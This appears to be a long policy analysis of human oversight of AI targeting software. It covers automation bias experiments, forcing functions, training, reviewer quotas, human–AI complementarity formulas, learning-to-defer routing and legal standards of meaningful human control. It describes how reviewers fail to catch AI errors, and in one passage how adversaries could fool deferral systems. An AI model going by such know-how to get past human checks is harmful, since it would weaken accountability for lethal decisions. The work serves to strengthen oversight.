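Romeo and Conti summarise an experiment in which 92 radiologists read mammograms with help from an AI. Heat maps marked the areas on which the AI based its suggestion. The maps improved accuracy when the suggestion was right and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest.

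Making explanations longer or shorter doesn't solve the problem. In the same review, complex explanations increased the mental load on people selecting job candidates, while very simple ones were especially misleading for psychiatrists when the AI recommended the wrong antidepressant. In a more hopeful study of 731 people solving mazes, overreliance fell in some conditions, apparently when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. A route through a maze is hard to find but easy to check. A claim such as "Trucks visited this building at night" is harder to check, unless the software links it to dated images that the officer can open.

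In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI add complexity that can itself compromise human control.

### Making people think before they accept

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty decisions. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. For each photographed meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

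Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence figure. In the forcing conditions, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then decide whether to revise (the order used in a machine check). The table covers the first half of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
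|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row follows from the first two, given that the AI was wrong about one meal in four. For the forcing conditions, the calculation is (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 ≈ 67.

Forcing made people much better at resisting wrong suggestions, but they still did far worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. It did not significantly improve performance across all meals. In the estimate above, participants gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right, and these nearly cancelled out because the AI was usually right. Forcing therefore seems to have made people somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong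 ones, but also less likely to accept suggestions in general, though the five-point loss could be due to chance.

If these effects carried over to a machine that is right nine times in ten, forcing would prevent about two errors in every 100 cases and cause four or five. It would then be worthwhile only if a wrong strike is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a lost valid target. Most people would probably put the ratio higher, at least where civilians are at risk.

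Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex, and that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Asking officers which version they prefer could therefore lead an army to buy the weaker safeguard. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, cautions that too much disruption can raise mental load and reduce performance.

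It is also unclear how well a task about meals predicts how professionals behave. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks that suited their work, whereas five of the nine with it used paid online workers who had no stake in the result. Some of the bias seen in laboratories may therefore be carelessness, which a forced pause would reduce more easily than an experienced analyst's misplaced trust in the machine.

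### Access to the evidence

Reviewers can catch only the errors their evidence exposes, so they need the drone's original video as well as sources for independent verification. If the screen shows the date of a building's record and a link to the newest satellite image beside the approval button, reviewers can check more easily and are less likely to forget.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested how the way evidence is presented affects how thoroughly people check an AI's recommendations. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard, and those who checked its recommendations more thoroughly chose more accurately. People checked less when the dashboard gave a single matching score than when it gave separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their choices were no worse.

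This is modest support for showing more detail. Thorough people may simply be better judges, and the experiment did not show that the extra checking prompted by a detailed display improves decisions. The added work is easier to calculate, since two extra minutes on each of 300 nominations comes to ten hours.

### Training with a machine that fails

A machine that has been right many times in a row can mislead even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

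Trainers can try to reduce automation bias by letting people see the machine fail before they depend on it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the system miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses later monitored the process more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the system's diagnoses more carefully, and they made just as many commission errors.

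The experiment was small, but the result makes sense, because the participants had learned that the system could miss a problem but had not seen it give a wrong answer. An analyst who has seen the software miss a launcher may check the unflagged video and still accept the label "launcher" on a load of pipe. Training therefore probably has to include each kind of failure that matters, and trainers have to update it whenever new software fails in new ways.

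Showing people an aid's failures can also make them too distrustful of it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that bad experiences with an aid affect people more strongly than good ones. In an experiment reviewed by Romeo and Conti, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than people who saw its strengths first, but they also underestimated what it could do. If software fails one time in three during training but one time in fifty in use, officers could end up rejecting its good advice. Trainers could reduce this risk by ending the course with a long set of cases in which the software fails at its true rate.

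Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That seems right if "prevented" means eliminated, but Bahner and colleagues reduced one of the two errors. Kupfer and colleagues found that even a warning about possible errors made people check more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. The West Point comparison can't settle whether training helps, because the cadets differed from the public in much more than their training.

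### Accountability for accuracy

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it first, but experiments disagree on whether accountability helps. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the experimenters had made them accountable.

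Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance checked more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more conscientious. Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing people's responsibility for a task, which they distinguish from requiring people to explain their decisions, did not increase checking. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks support as a remedy and that designers should make checking easier instead. The combat task suggests that this conclusion is a little too strong, but it was one small student experiment and doesn't outweigh the other two studies by much.

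What the army holds people accountable for probably also matters. An officer whose superiors count nominations cleared per shift has a reason to hurry. If they count only wrong strikes, she can protect her record by refusing every doubtful target, which is algorithm aversion again. She has a reason to distinguish valid targets from invalid ones only if they count both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The army would then have to investigate targets it didn't strike, and it would be unfair to blame her for errors that nothing on her screen could have revealed.

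### Known false cases

Airports test how well screeners spot rare threats by inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, a method called threat image projection. A screener who spots the weapon learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

The tests also counteract a problem with rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contained one than when 50 per cent did. They also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, so much of the change came from a general reluctance to report anything. But they looked at fewer objects in each image, which suggests they searched less thoroughly.

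A reviewer of accurate targeting software is in a similar position, but looks for wrong nominations instead of weapons. Suppose that 1,000 nominations include ten wrong ones, and the army adds 50 that it knows to be false, perhaps from old cases that investigators have resolved. Errors are now nearly six times as common. If the reviewer rejects 30 of the 50, the army can estimate that she catches 60 per cent of such errors, give or take 14 percentage points. It couldn't estimate this from the ten real errors, because it doesn't know which they are.

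The army should also insert 50 nominations known to be valid. Making errors more common could make her readier to reject everything, and the army could detect this only by measuring how often she rejects valid cases. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from such tests in visual search and examines whether it extends to targets that look unlike the test images. Whether it does matters a good deal in targeting, because the next real error may not resemble any case in the archive.

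With both sets, the tests add a tenth to the workload. They also create a danger that airports don't face. If a reviewer approves a false nomination and the software fails to remove it, the army could bomb a building it knew was civilian. The system should keep test cases out of any file that can reach a weapon, and reveal each test as soon as the reviewer has answered. A reviewer might also approve a real nomination believing it is only a test, so she needs to know that she will be held responsible for every approval.

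### Limits on cases per reviewer

None of these measures will do much if reviewers have only seconds for each case. Limiting the number of cases gives reviewers time to check each one properly.

The right limit on nominations depends on the reviewer's other duties. Prével and Lo Bue describe a simulated rescue mission in which people worked with four, eight or twelve robots. Those who only directed the robots' exploration, or only searched the screen for victims, achieved more with more robots. Those who did both jobs performed worse with twelve robots than with eight. An officer who also answers the radio should probably get fewer nominations than one who only reviews them.

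A limit on reviewers' workload has to restrict the machine's output too, or nominations will go out of date while they wait. If the software's own ranking determines which nominations reviewers see, the limit improves the checking of each one but gives the software more influence over which targets a human considers at all. The limit has no practical effect if officers may approve the backlog in bulk at the end of a shift.

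### When the organisation rewards acceptance

In a 2024 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues divide the causes of automation bias into three levels and make a recommendation for each.

| Level | What it includes | Main case | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knowledge, experience, and trust in oneself and in the system | Tesla's Autopilot | Set standards for what users must understand |
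| Technical design | The interface and the feedback it gives | Airbus and Boeing aircraft | Keep to a consistent design philosophy and explain any departure |
| Organisation | Training, procedures and policy | Patriot and Aegis | Review policies regularly as technology and goals change |

Airbus and Boeing aircraft show why no single design is best. Airbus software sets limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing's traditionally warns pilots but lets them exceed the limits. Both approaches have good safety records when manufacturers and airlines apply them consistently. Boeing then added software to the 737 Max that could push the nose down, and did not explain the change adequately to pilots. Two crashes killed 346 people. Pilots could override the software, but they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

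A remedy at one level can fail because of a problem at another. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them an update with more prominent alerts for inattentive drivers. The update added no training, and drivers could easily ignore the instructions. Four months later the American road safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update.

Armed forces can cancel the benefit of a good display by rewarding approval. Suppose that ten of every 100 nominations are wrong and orders require staff to approve at least 95. A reviewer who made no mistakes would approve only 90, so staff who meet the quota will let at least five wrong strikes go ahead, even if the display marks every error in red and every officer understands it.

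Few armies would write down a quota for approving targets, but promotions based on the number of targets approved could have much the same effect, as could a commander who demands an explanation only for refusals. If refusing a nomination requires a written justification and approving it takes one keystroke, a tired officer has a reason to approve. Requiring a short written reason for both would remove that difference and add perhaps a minute to each approval.

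## When a human and a machine together do better than either alone

Even with a clear display, good training and enough time, a reviewer can make a machine's results worse by overruling it when it is right. One way for an army to avoid this is to find out which parts of the job people and machines each do better, then divide the work accordingly.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on air navigation and traffic control that included 11 statements comparing people with the machines of the time. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from examples, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and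 then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

Engineers still cite the list despite decades of criticism. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* argues that it has lasted because it meets six criteria for a good scientific theory, including plausibility. Some of its entries are out of date, since cheap cameras now see in near darkness and computers store far more than anyone can remember. Any such list needs new measurements as machines change.

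Even an updated list is open to a second objection, that automating one task changes the human's remaining tasks. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An operator whose work has been automated has to watch for rare failures, which even a motivated person cannot do well for more than about half an hour. Her skills also fade without practice. And if designers automated a decision because the computer makes it better, she has no good basis for judging whether the computer is right. An analyst who identifies 80 per cent of vehicles correctly when she studies every video may therefore do worse once software leaves her only the difficult videos.

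### Testing the usual division of labour

In military versions of the list, machines usually do the scanning, tracking and calculation, while people interpret unusual context and intent and make value judgements. In a UK government concept note from May 2024, Walker and Smeddle write that AI suits complex problems that can be solved by analysis, while people are better at handling uncertainty through creativity, intuition and experience. Recent evidence supports some parts of this division better than others.

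*Scanning.* Software can watch more video than any staff could, but it may miss what matters. Livingstone reported in March 2026 that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, though a similar figure circulated in 2024, so hers may describe an older version. She also quoted a Ukrainian drone maker as saying that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the Army found that the drone had gone undetected, although the defences intercepted most of the attack. A human lookout might also have missed it, but the incident is a reason not to treat scanning as solved.

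The case for using machines is strongest in tracking and calculation, at least for fixed targets. Mary Cummings argued in *Technology and Society* in 2019 that the division of work between humans and machines should depend on the level of uncertainty. She trusted missiles with fixed, well-mapped targets but left moving targets to people, because image classifiers failed on unusual views, such as a school bus lying on its side. Her examples are old, but the Ukrainian complaint about camouflage suggests that the problem remains.

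*Unusual context.* Walker and Smeddle think people can often guess what is missing from their data, which is harder for machines. The Minab case partly supports this. A human analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. But other people reviewed the building several times without correcting the record, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People can notice an odd detail that no one told them to look for, but they do so unreliably, and the rest of the staff may never hear about it.

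In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader argues that software cannot replace human judgement in close ground combat. A figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire. He writes that soldiers infer intent from behaviour and social cues, whereas software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned, and that more data won't change this.

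Ramos may be right about how the software works, but an army also needs to know how often the software and its soldiers each get the answer right. A program that doesn't understand what laundry is could still tell it from a rifle more often than an exhausted soldier can. Testing this is difficult because it requires scenes in which investigators later established what the person intended. Ramos's own mistake shows that human judgement can fail too. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine gunners all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He accepts that software that flags contradictions between sensors might have helped, and objects only to letting it make the decision.

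Deciding how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a rocket launcher is a value judgement. No accuracy test can show whether a person or a machine does it better, because there is no agreed answer to score against. The case for keeping this decision human has to be moral or legal.

### The condition for complementarity

A human and a machine show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. Doing better than the human alone is not enough. If the human alone is right 80 per cent of the time, the machine alone 90 per cent and the team 85 per cent, the team improves on the human but is less accurate than the machine.

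For a question with two possible answers, such as "launcher or not", the condition is easy to derive. Let *h* be the human's accuracy and *m* the machine's, and assume that their errors are independent. They are both right in a share *hm* of cases, and the team then has the right answer. They disagree in a share *h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*), where exactly one of them is right. If the team picks the right side in a share *q* of disagreements,

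team accuracy = *hm* + *q*[*h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*)].

With *h* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.9, this is 0.72 + 0.26*q*. The team beats the machine when

0.72 + 0.26*q* > 0.9, so *q* > 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69 per cent.

If the team settles each disagreement between the human and the machine by tossing a coin, it gets 85 per cent of cases right. Settling every disagreement correctly would raise that to 98 per cent, because the human and the machine are both wrong in the remaining 2 per cent.

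The 69 per cent is also how often the machine is right when the two disagree. A team that always sides with the machine only matches its accuracy. Out of 100 vehicles, they disagree about 26. The machine is right about 18 of these and the human about eight. Each time the team overrules the machine, it gets one more vehicle right than the machine would if the overruling is correct, and one fewer if it is wrong. So the team beats the machine only if more than half of its overrulings are correct. This holds even when the errors are not independent, and an army can check how many overrulings were correct whenever it learns the truth about the disputed cases.

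The condition gets harder to meet as the gap in accuracy between the human and the machine widens. If the human is right 60 per cent of the time and the machine 95 per cent, they disagree on about 41 vehicles in 100, and the human is right on only three of those. The team has to resolve about 93 per cent of the disagreements correctly to do better than the machine alone.

Discussion can help more when a question has more than two possible answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team may then choose an answer that neither partner first proposed. If an analyst identifies a truck as a launcher and software labels it a pipe, they might together work out that it is a crane, a kind of gain the formula leaves out.

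### When both rely on the same faulty data

People and machines often make the same mistakes because they use the same records. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for this. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

(1 − *h*)(1 − *m*) + *ρ*√[*h*(1 − *h*)*m*(1 − *m*)].

For the human and machine above, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12*ρ*.

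| Out of 100 vehicles | Independent errors (*ρ* = 0) | Correlated errors (*ρ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the machine right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the human right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Disagreements the team must resolve correctly to beat the machine | 69% | 86% |
| Best possible team accuracy | 98% | 92% |
| Errors among the cases where they agree | 2.7% | 9.3% |

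The last row matters most for authorisation. The machine alone is wrong 10 per cent of the time. With correlated errors, a nomination that the human independently agrees with is still wrong 9.3 per cent of the time, so a commander learns almost nothing from the agreement. Correlated errors also make the human and the machine agree more often, which may make her more confident. At a correlation of two-thirds, the human repeats all the machine's errors, so the team cannot do better than the machine alone, however well it handles disagreements.

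Guo and colleagues also give a general threshold for how much correlation a team can tolerate, but it is an approximation for partners who do little better than guessing. For accuracies of 80 and 90 per cent, it gives a threshold of 3.1, although no correlation can exceed 1.

At Minab, the outdated classification reached both the software and the people using it, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Decoder describes a target database that dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual entry, and should have been replaced years ago. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. Only a source outside the database would expose such an error. Ramos's platoon may have had a related problem. If his gunners already knew what the snipers had reported, their confirmation was weaker evidence than it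 seemed.

### What the experiments found

The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the team did better.

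| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
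| The same, where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Pairs did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, although the gain on creation tasks could be due to chance. Most of targeting involves choosing among set options, but drafting several plans for a strike is closer to creation.

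The formula helps explain the last two rows. One research team used the same design for three tasks, two of which illustrate the contrast. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 and the pair 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 and the pair 69. If each task had two possible answers and the human's and AI's errors were independent, the pair resolved about 86 per cent of disagreements correctly for the birds and needed 61 per cent to match the better partner alone. For the reviews, it resolved about 60 per cent correctly and needed 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the human made the final decision, an arrangement that does the most harm when the human is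 the weaker partner.

The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular headquarters. Comparing the team with whichever partner scored higher is also slightly harsh, because luck can inflate the higher score. When law or ethics reserves a task for people, using the machine alone isn't an option, so the +0.64 is the more relevant figure, as Vaccaro and colleagues accept.

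*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, which suggested that the losses might be disappearing. A newer analysis by the original researchers, a useful though not independent replication, makes this less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. Teams again beat humans alone (+0.53) but fell short of the better partner working alone (−0.35). Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and without eight outliers the loss shrinks to −0.20. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

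The 2024 and 2026 analyses differ on how far dividing the work helps. MIT Sloan summarises the lesson of the 2024 analysis as letting humans and AI each do what they do best, but only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far from significant. In the 2026 analysis, teams with some division of labour did significantly better relative to the better partner. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis, because those experiments may differ in other ways and because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes from the earlier data that where the AI is already stronger, people have repeatedly made results worse unless someone designed the collaboration deliberately.

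### Sending each case to the human or the machine

One design divides cases, rather than tasks, between the human and the machine. In *learning to defer*, software estimates how likely the machine is to be right about each case *x*, *m*(*x*), and how likely the human is, *h*(*x*). It sends the case to the human if *h*(*x*) − *c* > *m*(*x*), where *c* is a penalty for using the human's time. A simpler version sends the human every case in which the machine's confidence is below a fixed threshold. An army could also refer each case whose prediction set contains several labels.

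Suppose 80 of 100 vehicles are in plain view and 20 are partly hidden.

| Who labels the vehicle | 80 in plain view | 20 partly hidden | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 97% right | 62% right | 90% |
| Human | 80% right | 80% right | 80% |
| Machine for vehicles in plain view, human for hidden ones | 97% right | 80% right | 93.6% |

The team does better than the machine alone without anyone having to settle a disagreement, and the analyst does a fifth of the work. A person can still decide on every strike, because the software has only labelled the vehicles.

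*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a system that also chooses among several people. The system chose more suitable experts for images than did a rule that used the classifier when its confidence was at least 50 per cent and otherwise picked an expert at random. The experts were simulated from real people's labels, so the test couldn't show how people respond when software gives them only the difficult cases.

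That response could cancel the benefit. If a long run of hidden vehicles tires the analyst and her accuracy on them falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the team's accuracy drops to 89.6 per cent, slightly below the machine alone. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) observe that most earlier systems assume a person's reliability never changes. Their system adjusts to the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested it on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, where researchers can look up the right answer.

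War makes this harder. People most need to see the unfamiliar cases, but software that misidentifies a new decoy with high confidence never refers it to them. Referral also may not help. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people and AI together did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike its training data.

An enemy will also adapt. Altered markings could cause the software to mislabel vehicles with high confidence, or to send so many uncertain cases to the analysts that they can't keep up. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes itself as the first study of such attacks on these systems, so the defences are still at an early stage.

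The software must also be told who was right, but after a strike an army often doesn't know. The military delayed its intelligence review of the Minab school strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July 2026 members of Congress were demanding the investigation's unpublished findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. An ordinary strike on a truck may be checked only once, by a drone. If the assessor relies on the record that led to the strike, the software will count a wrong label as correct and send the next similar case the same way.

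A partial remedy is to have people check a random sample of the labels the software is confident about. An analyst with separate evidence might check 50 of every 1,000. If 3 per cent of the labels are normally wrong, she should find one or two errors. If decoys push the error rate to 30 per cent, she should find about 15, and the army will know something has changed before it bombs several hundred decoys.

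### One allocation for the strike on the truck

The strike on the suspected rocket launcher allows about twenty minutes from detection to release. The table gives one way to divide it.

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software searches all the video, and an analyst watches a random sample of what it did not flag | Nobody can watch forty square kilometres for hours, and the sample reveals what camouflage hides from the software |
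| Tracking | Software, which alerts an analyst whenever it loses the truck | The work is continuous and easy to test, but the software may resume with a different truck |
| Identification | An analyst labels the truck from the original video, then sees the software's separate label, and a patrol looks if they differ | Each may catch the other's errors, and the patrol has evidence that neither of them used |
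| Lawfulness | The commander, with her legal adviser, while software searches for protected sites nearby | The answer depends on what the truck is being used for today, and a search of registers is routine |
| Civilian harm | Software calculates the blast area, an analyst estimates who is inside it, and the commander weighs the harm against the military advantage | Blast is physics, who is home at noon depends on local knowledge, and the weighing has no correct score |
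| Weapon and time | Software works out the best plan of each kind, including waiting, and the commander chooses | Software compares many combinations quickly, but choosing between risk to the depot and risk to the farmhouse is a value judgement |
| Release | The commander | She has made the judgements on which the strike depends and can tell whether new information undermines them |
| Aborting | Either the operator or the software can stop the missile | A wrong stop usually costs a missile and some time, and a missed one may kill a family |
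| Assessment | Analysts who did not nominate the truck, using new images and reports from the ground | People who chose a target have a reason to believe they were right, and old records would repeat old errors |

Identification is the task most likely to be reassigned. The army should test its analysts and its software on vehicles whose identity it knows, including hidden ones and decoys. If the analysts are right less than half the time when they overrule the software, overruling it makes the results worse. The analysts would then be more useful finding out who lives in the farmhouse or telling the patrol where to look.

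The patrol is also the slowest part of the plan. If it needs forty minutes to reach the barn, the commander must either wait, while more rockets may land on the depot, or strike a truck that her analyst and her software disagree about. Given the accuracies above, the software would be right in about 69 per cent of such disagreements. She would accept those odds for photographing the truck, but probably not for destroying it sixty metres from a house where a family may be asleep.

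## What law, ethics and official policy require of the human

Even if software identified vehicles better than any analyst, many people would still want a human to decide whether to kill the crew of a rocket launcher. Their reasons differ, and so do the arrangements they would accept.

### Answerability, legal judgement and individual decision

Someone who calls for human control over weapons may mean any of three things:

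- *Answerability*: a human must be answerable for every strike.
- *Legal judgement*: humans must judge whether a strike is lawful, including whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.
- *Individual decision*: a human must decide on each target.

A commander who laid CAPTOR mines in deep water was accountable for them and could judge beforehand that enemy submarines would be lawful targets, but she never decided to sink a particular submarine. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target that Lavender nominated did decide on each one, but checking that a target is male does not amount to judging whether the strike is lawful.

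| Arrangement | Answerability | Legal judgement | Individual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Yes, though blaming the approver is fair only if she could tell when to refuse | Only if the approver judges lawfulness and harm as well as the label | Yes |
| Selection from options | Yes, with the same condition | Only if the person judges the chosen target by itself, and not just against the others | Yes |
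| Supervision with veto | Yes, mainly for whoever switched the system on | Mostly beforehand, for a class of targets | Only if the supervisor has time to consider each one |
| Delegation within limits | Yes, for the commander who set the limits | Beforehand only | No |
| Machine check | Yes | Yes, if the first judgement covers lawfulness and harm | Yes |

The law of armed conflict clearly requires that people answer for attacks, since it binds states and people and cannot bind a machine. It gives machines a larger role in legal judgement. A commander may rely on software for the radius of a blast, much as she relies on a staff officer, but she must still decide whether the expected deaths are excessive. States disagree most about whether a human must decide on each individual attack. Existing practice suggests that the law does not require this for every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe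 that no state has challenged the autonomy of rocket defences such as Israel's Iron Dome in international talks.

### "Meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgment

Article 36, a British campaign group, made *meaningful human control* central to the debate with a series of papers from 2013 on. The phrase means that people keep enough control over individual attacks to satisfy law and ethics, and that their control is more than a formality. States have never agreed how much control this requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this vagueness helped the phrase spread, because governments that could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is could still discuss how much control any weapon needs.

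The United States uses a different standard. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as quoted by NDTV, requires that a weapon's design leave its users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

*Control* implies that a person can affect what the weapon does, whereas *judgment* may require only that a person has thought about what it will do. A commander who sends a loitering munition into an area ten kilometres square exercises judgment when she chooses the area. If the radio link then fails, she has no control over which vehicle the munition hits. She could plausibly meet the American standard, but she would struggle to show meaningful control over the individual attack.

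"Appropriate" also lets the required level vary with the weapon and the situation. That is sensible for missile defence, but it makes a breach hard to identify. "Meaningful" has much the same problem, since an army could claim that any key press is meaningful.

### Three roles for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to make "meaningful" human control more specific by asking what the human is there to do. They identify three roles and require human control to fulfil all of them.

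As a *fail-safe actor*, the human stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. Machines and people perceive the world differently and so make different mistakes. Researchers have tricked image classifiers into labeling a school bus an ostrich and a turtle a rifle. A weapon that errs less often than soldiers may still make errors that a soldier would easily catch. This argument from complementarity holds only when the person has enough time and evidence to catch those errors without stopping too many correct attacks, and a Patriot crew with ten seconds and an icon to judge by has too little of both.

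As a *bearer of accountability* (their term is "accountability attractor"), the human makes it possible to punish someone for a war crime. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge. If a munition attacks an ambulance because of a perceptual error that nobody foresaw, the commander did not intend the attack, and the engineers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each point to their limited part in it. Perhaps nobody is guilty, although a soldier who knowingly attacked the ambulance would be.

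The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a conscientious commander uses such a weapon only where she can tell that its attacks will be permissible, and that a commander who uses it elsewhere is responsible. Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, defines the control a commander needs. She controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur in those situations without it. He accepts that she may control only the probability of an outcome. On this view, a commander who knows that her munition has a 15 per cent chance of hitting a civilian truck is answerable for taking that risk.

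Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that in a crowded, changing place she cannot know whether the situation resembles the one she planned for, so she cannot know the risk. That seems right for a town. But the gap can also arise without machines. The F-15 pilots who shot down two American helicopters in 1994 also made a mistake without intending the result, and a court could have had similar difficulty finding a war crime. Delegation adds to the difficulty by removing the person who might have been reckless at the moment of attack.

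Finally, the human serves as a *moral agent*, ensuring that a being capable of moral decisions makes the decision to kill. This role rests on the argument from dignity, discussed below.

### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. A ban on all autonomy would outlaw rocket defences that few people object to, while requiring control only at the planning stage would allow a munition to search for targets among civilians for hours. They propose if-then "bridge rules" that set the minimum level of control for a weapon based on what it attacks, where it operates and how it works.

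By default, a human would have to choose the target personally or select it from a program's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions:

| Situation | Least control that might be acceptable |
|---|---|
| Defence against objects such as incoming shells | Supervision with veto |
| Planned attacks on targets that people chose earlier | Authorisation, to confirm that nothing has changed |
| Attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or some deserts | Authorisation, so that someone can check for people who are surrendering or wounded |
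| Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms | Normally no exception |

They reject letting a machine choose targets within set limits unless the area is so small and the duration so short that the choice of target can be traced to a person. They count a salvo against "that specific line of enemy tanks" as a human choice, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

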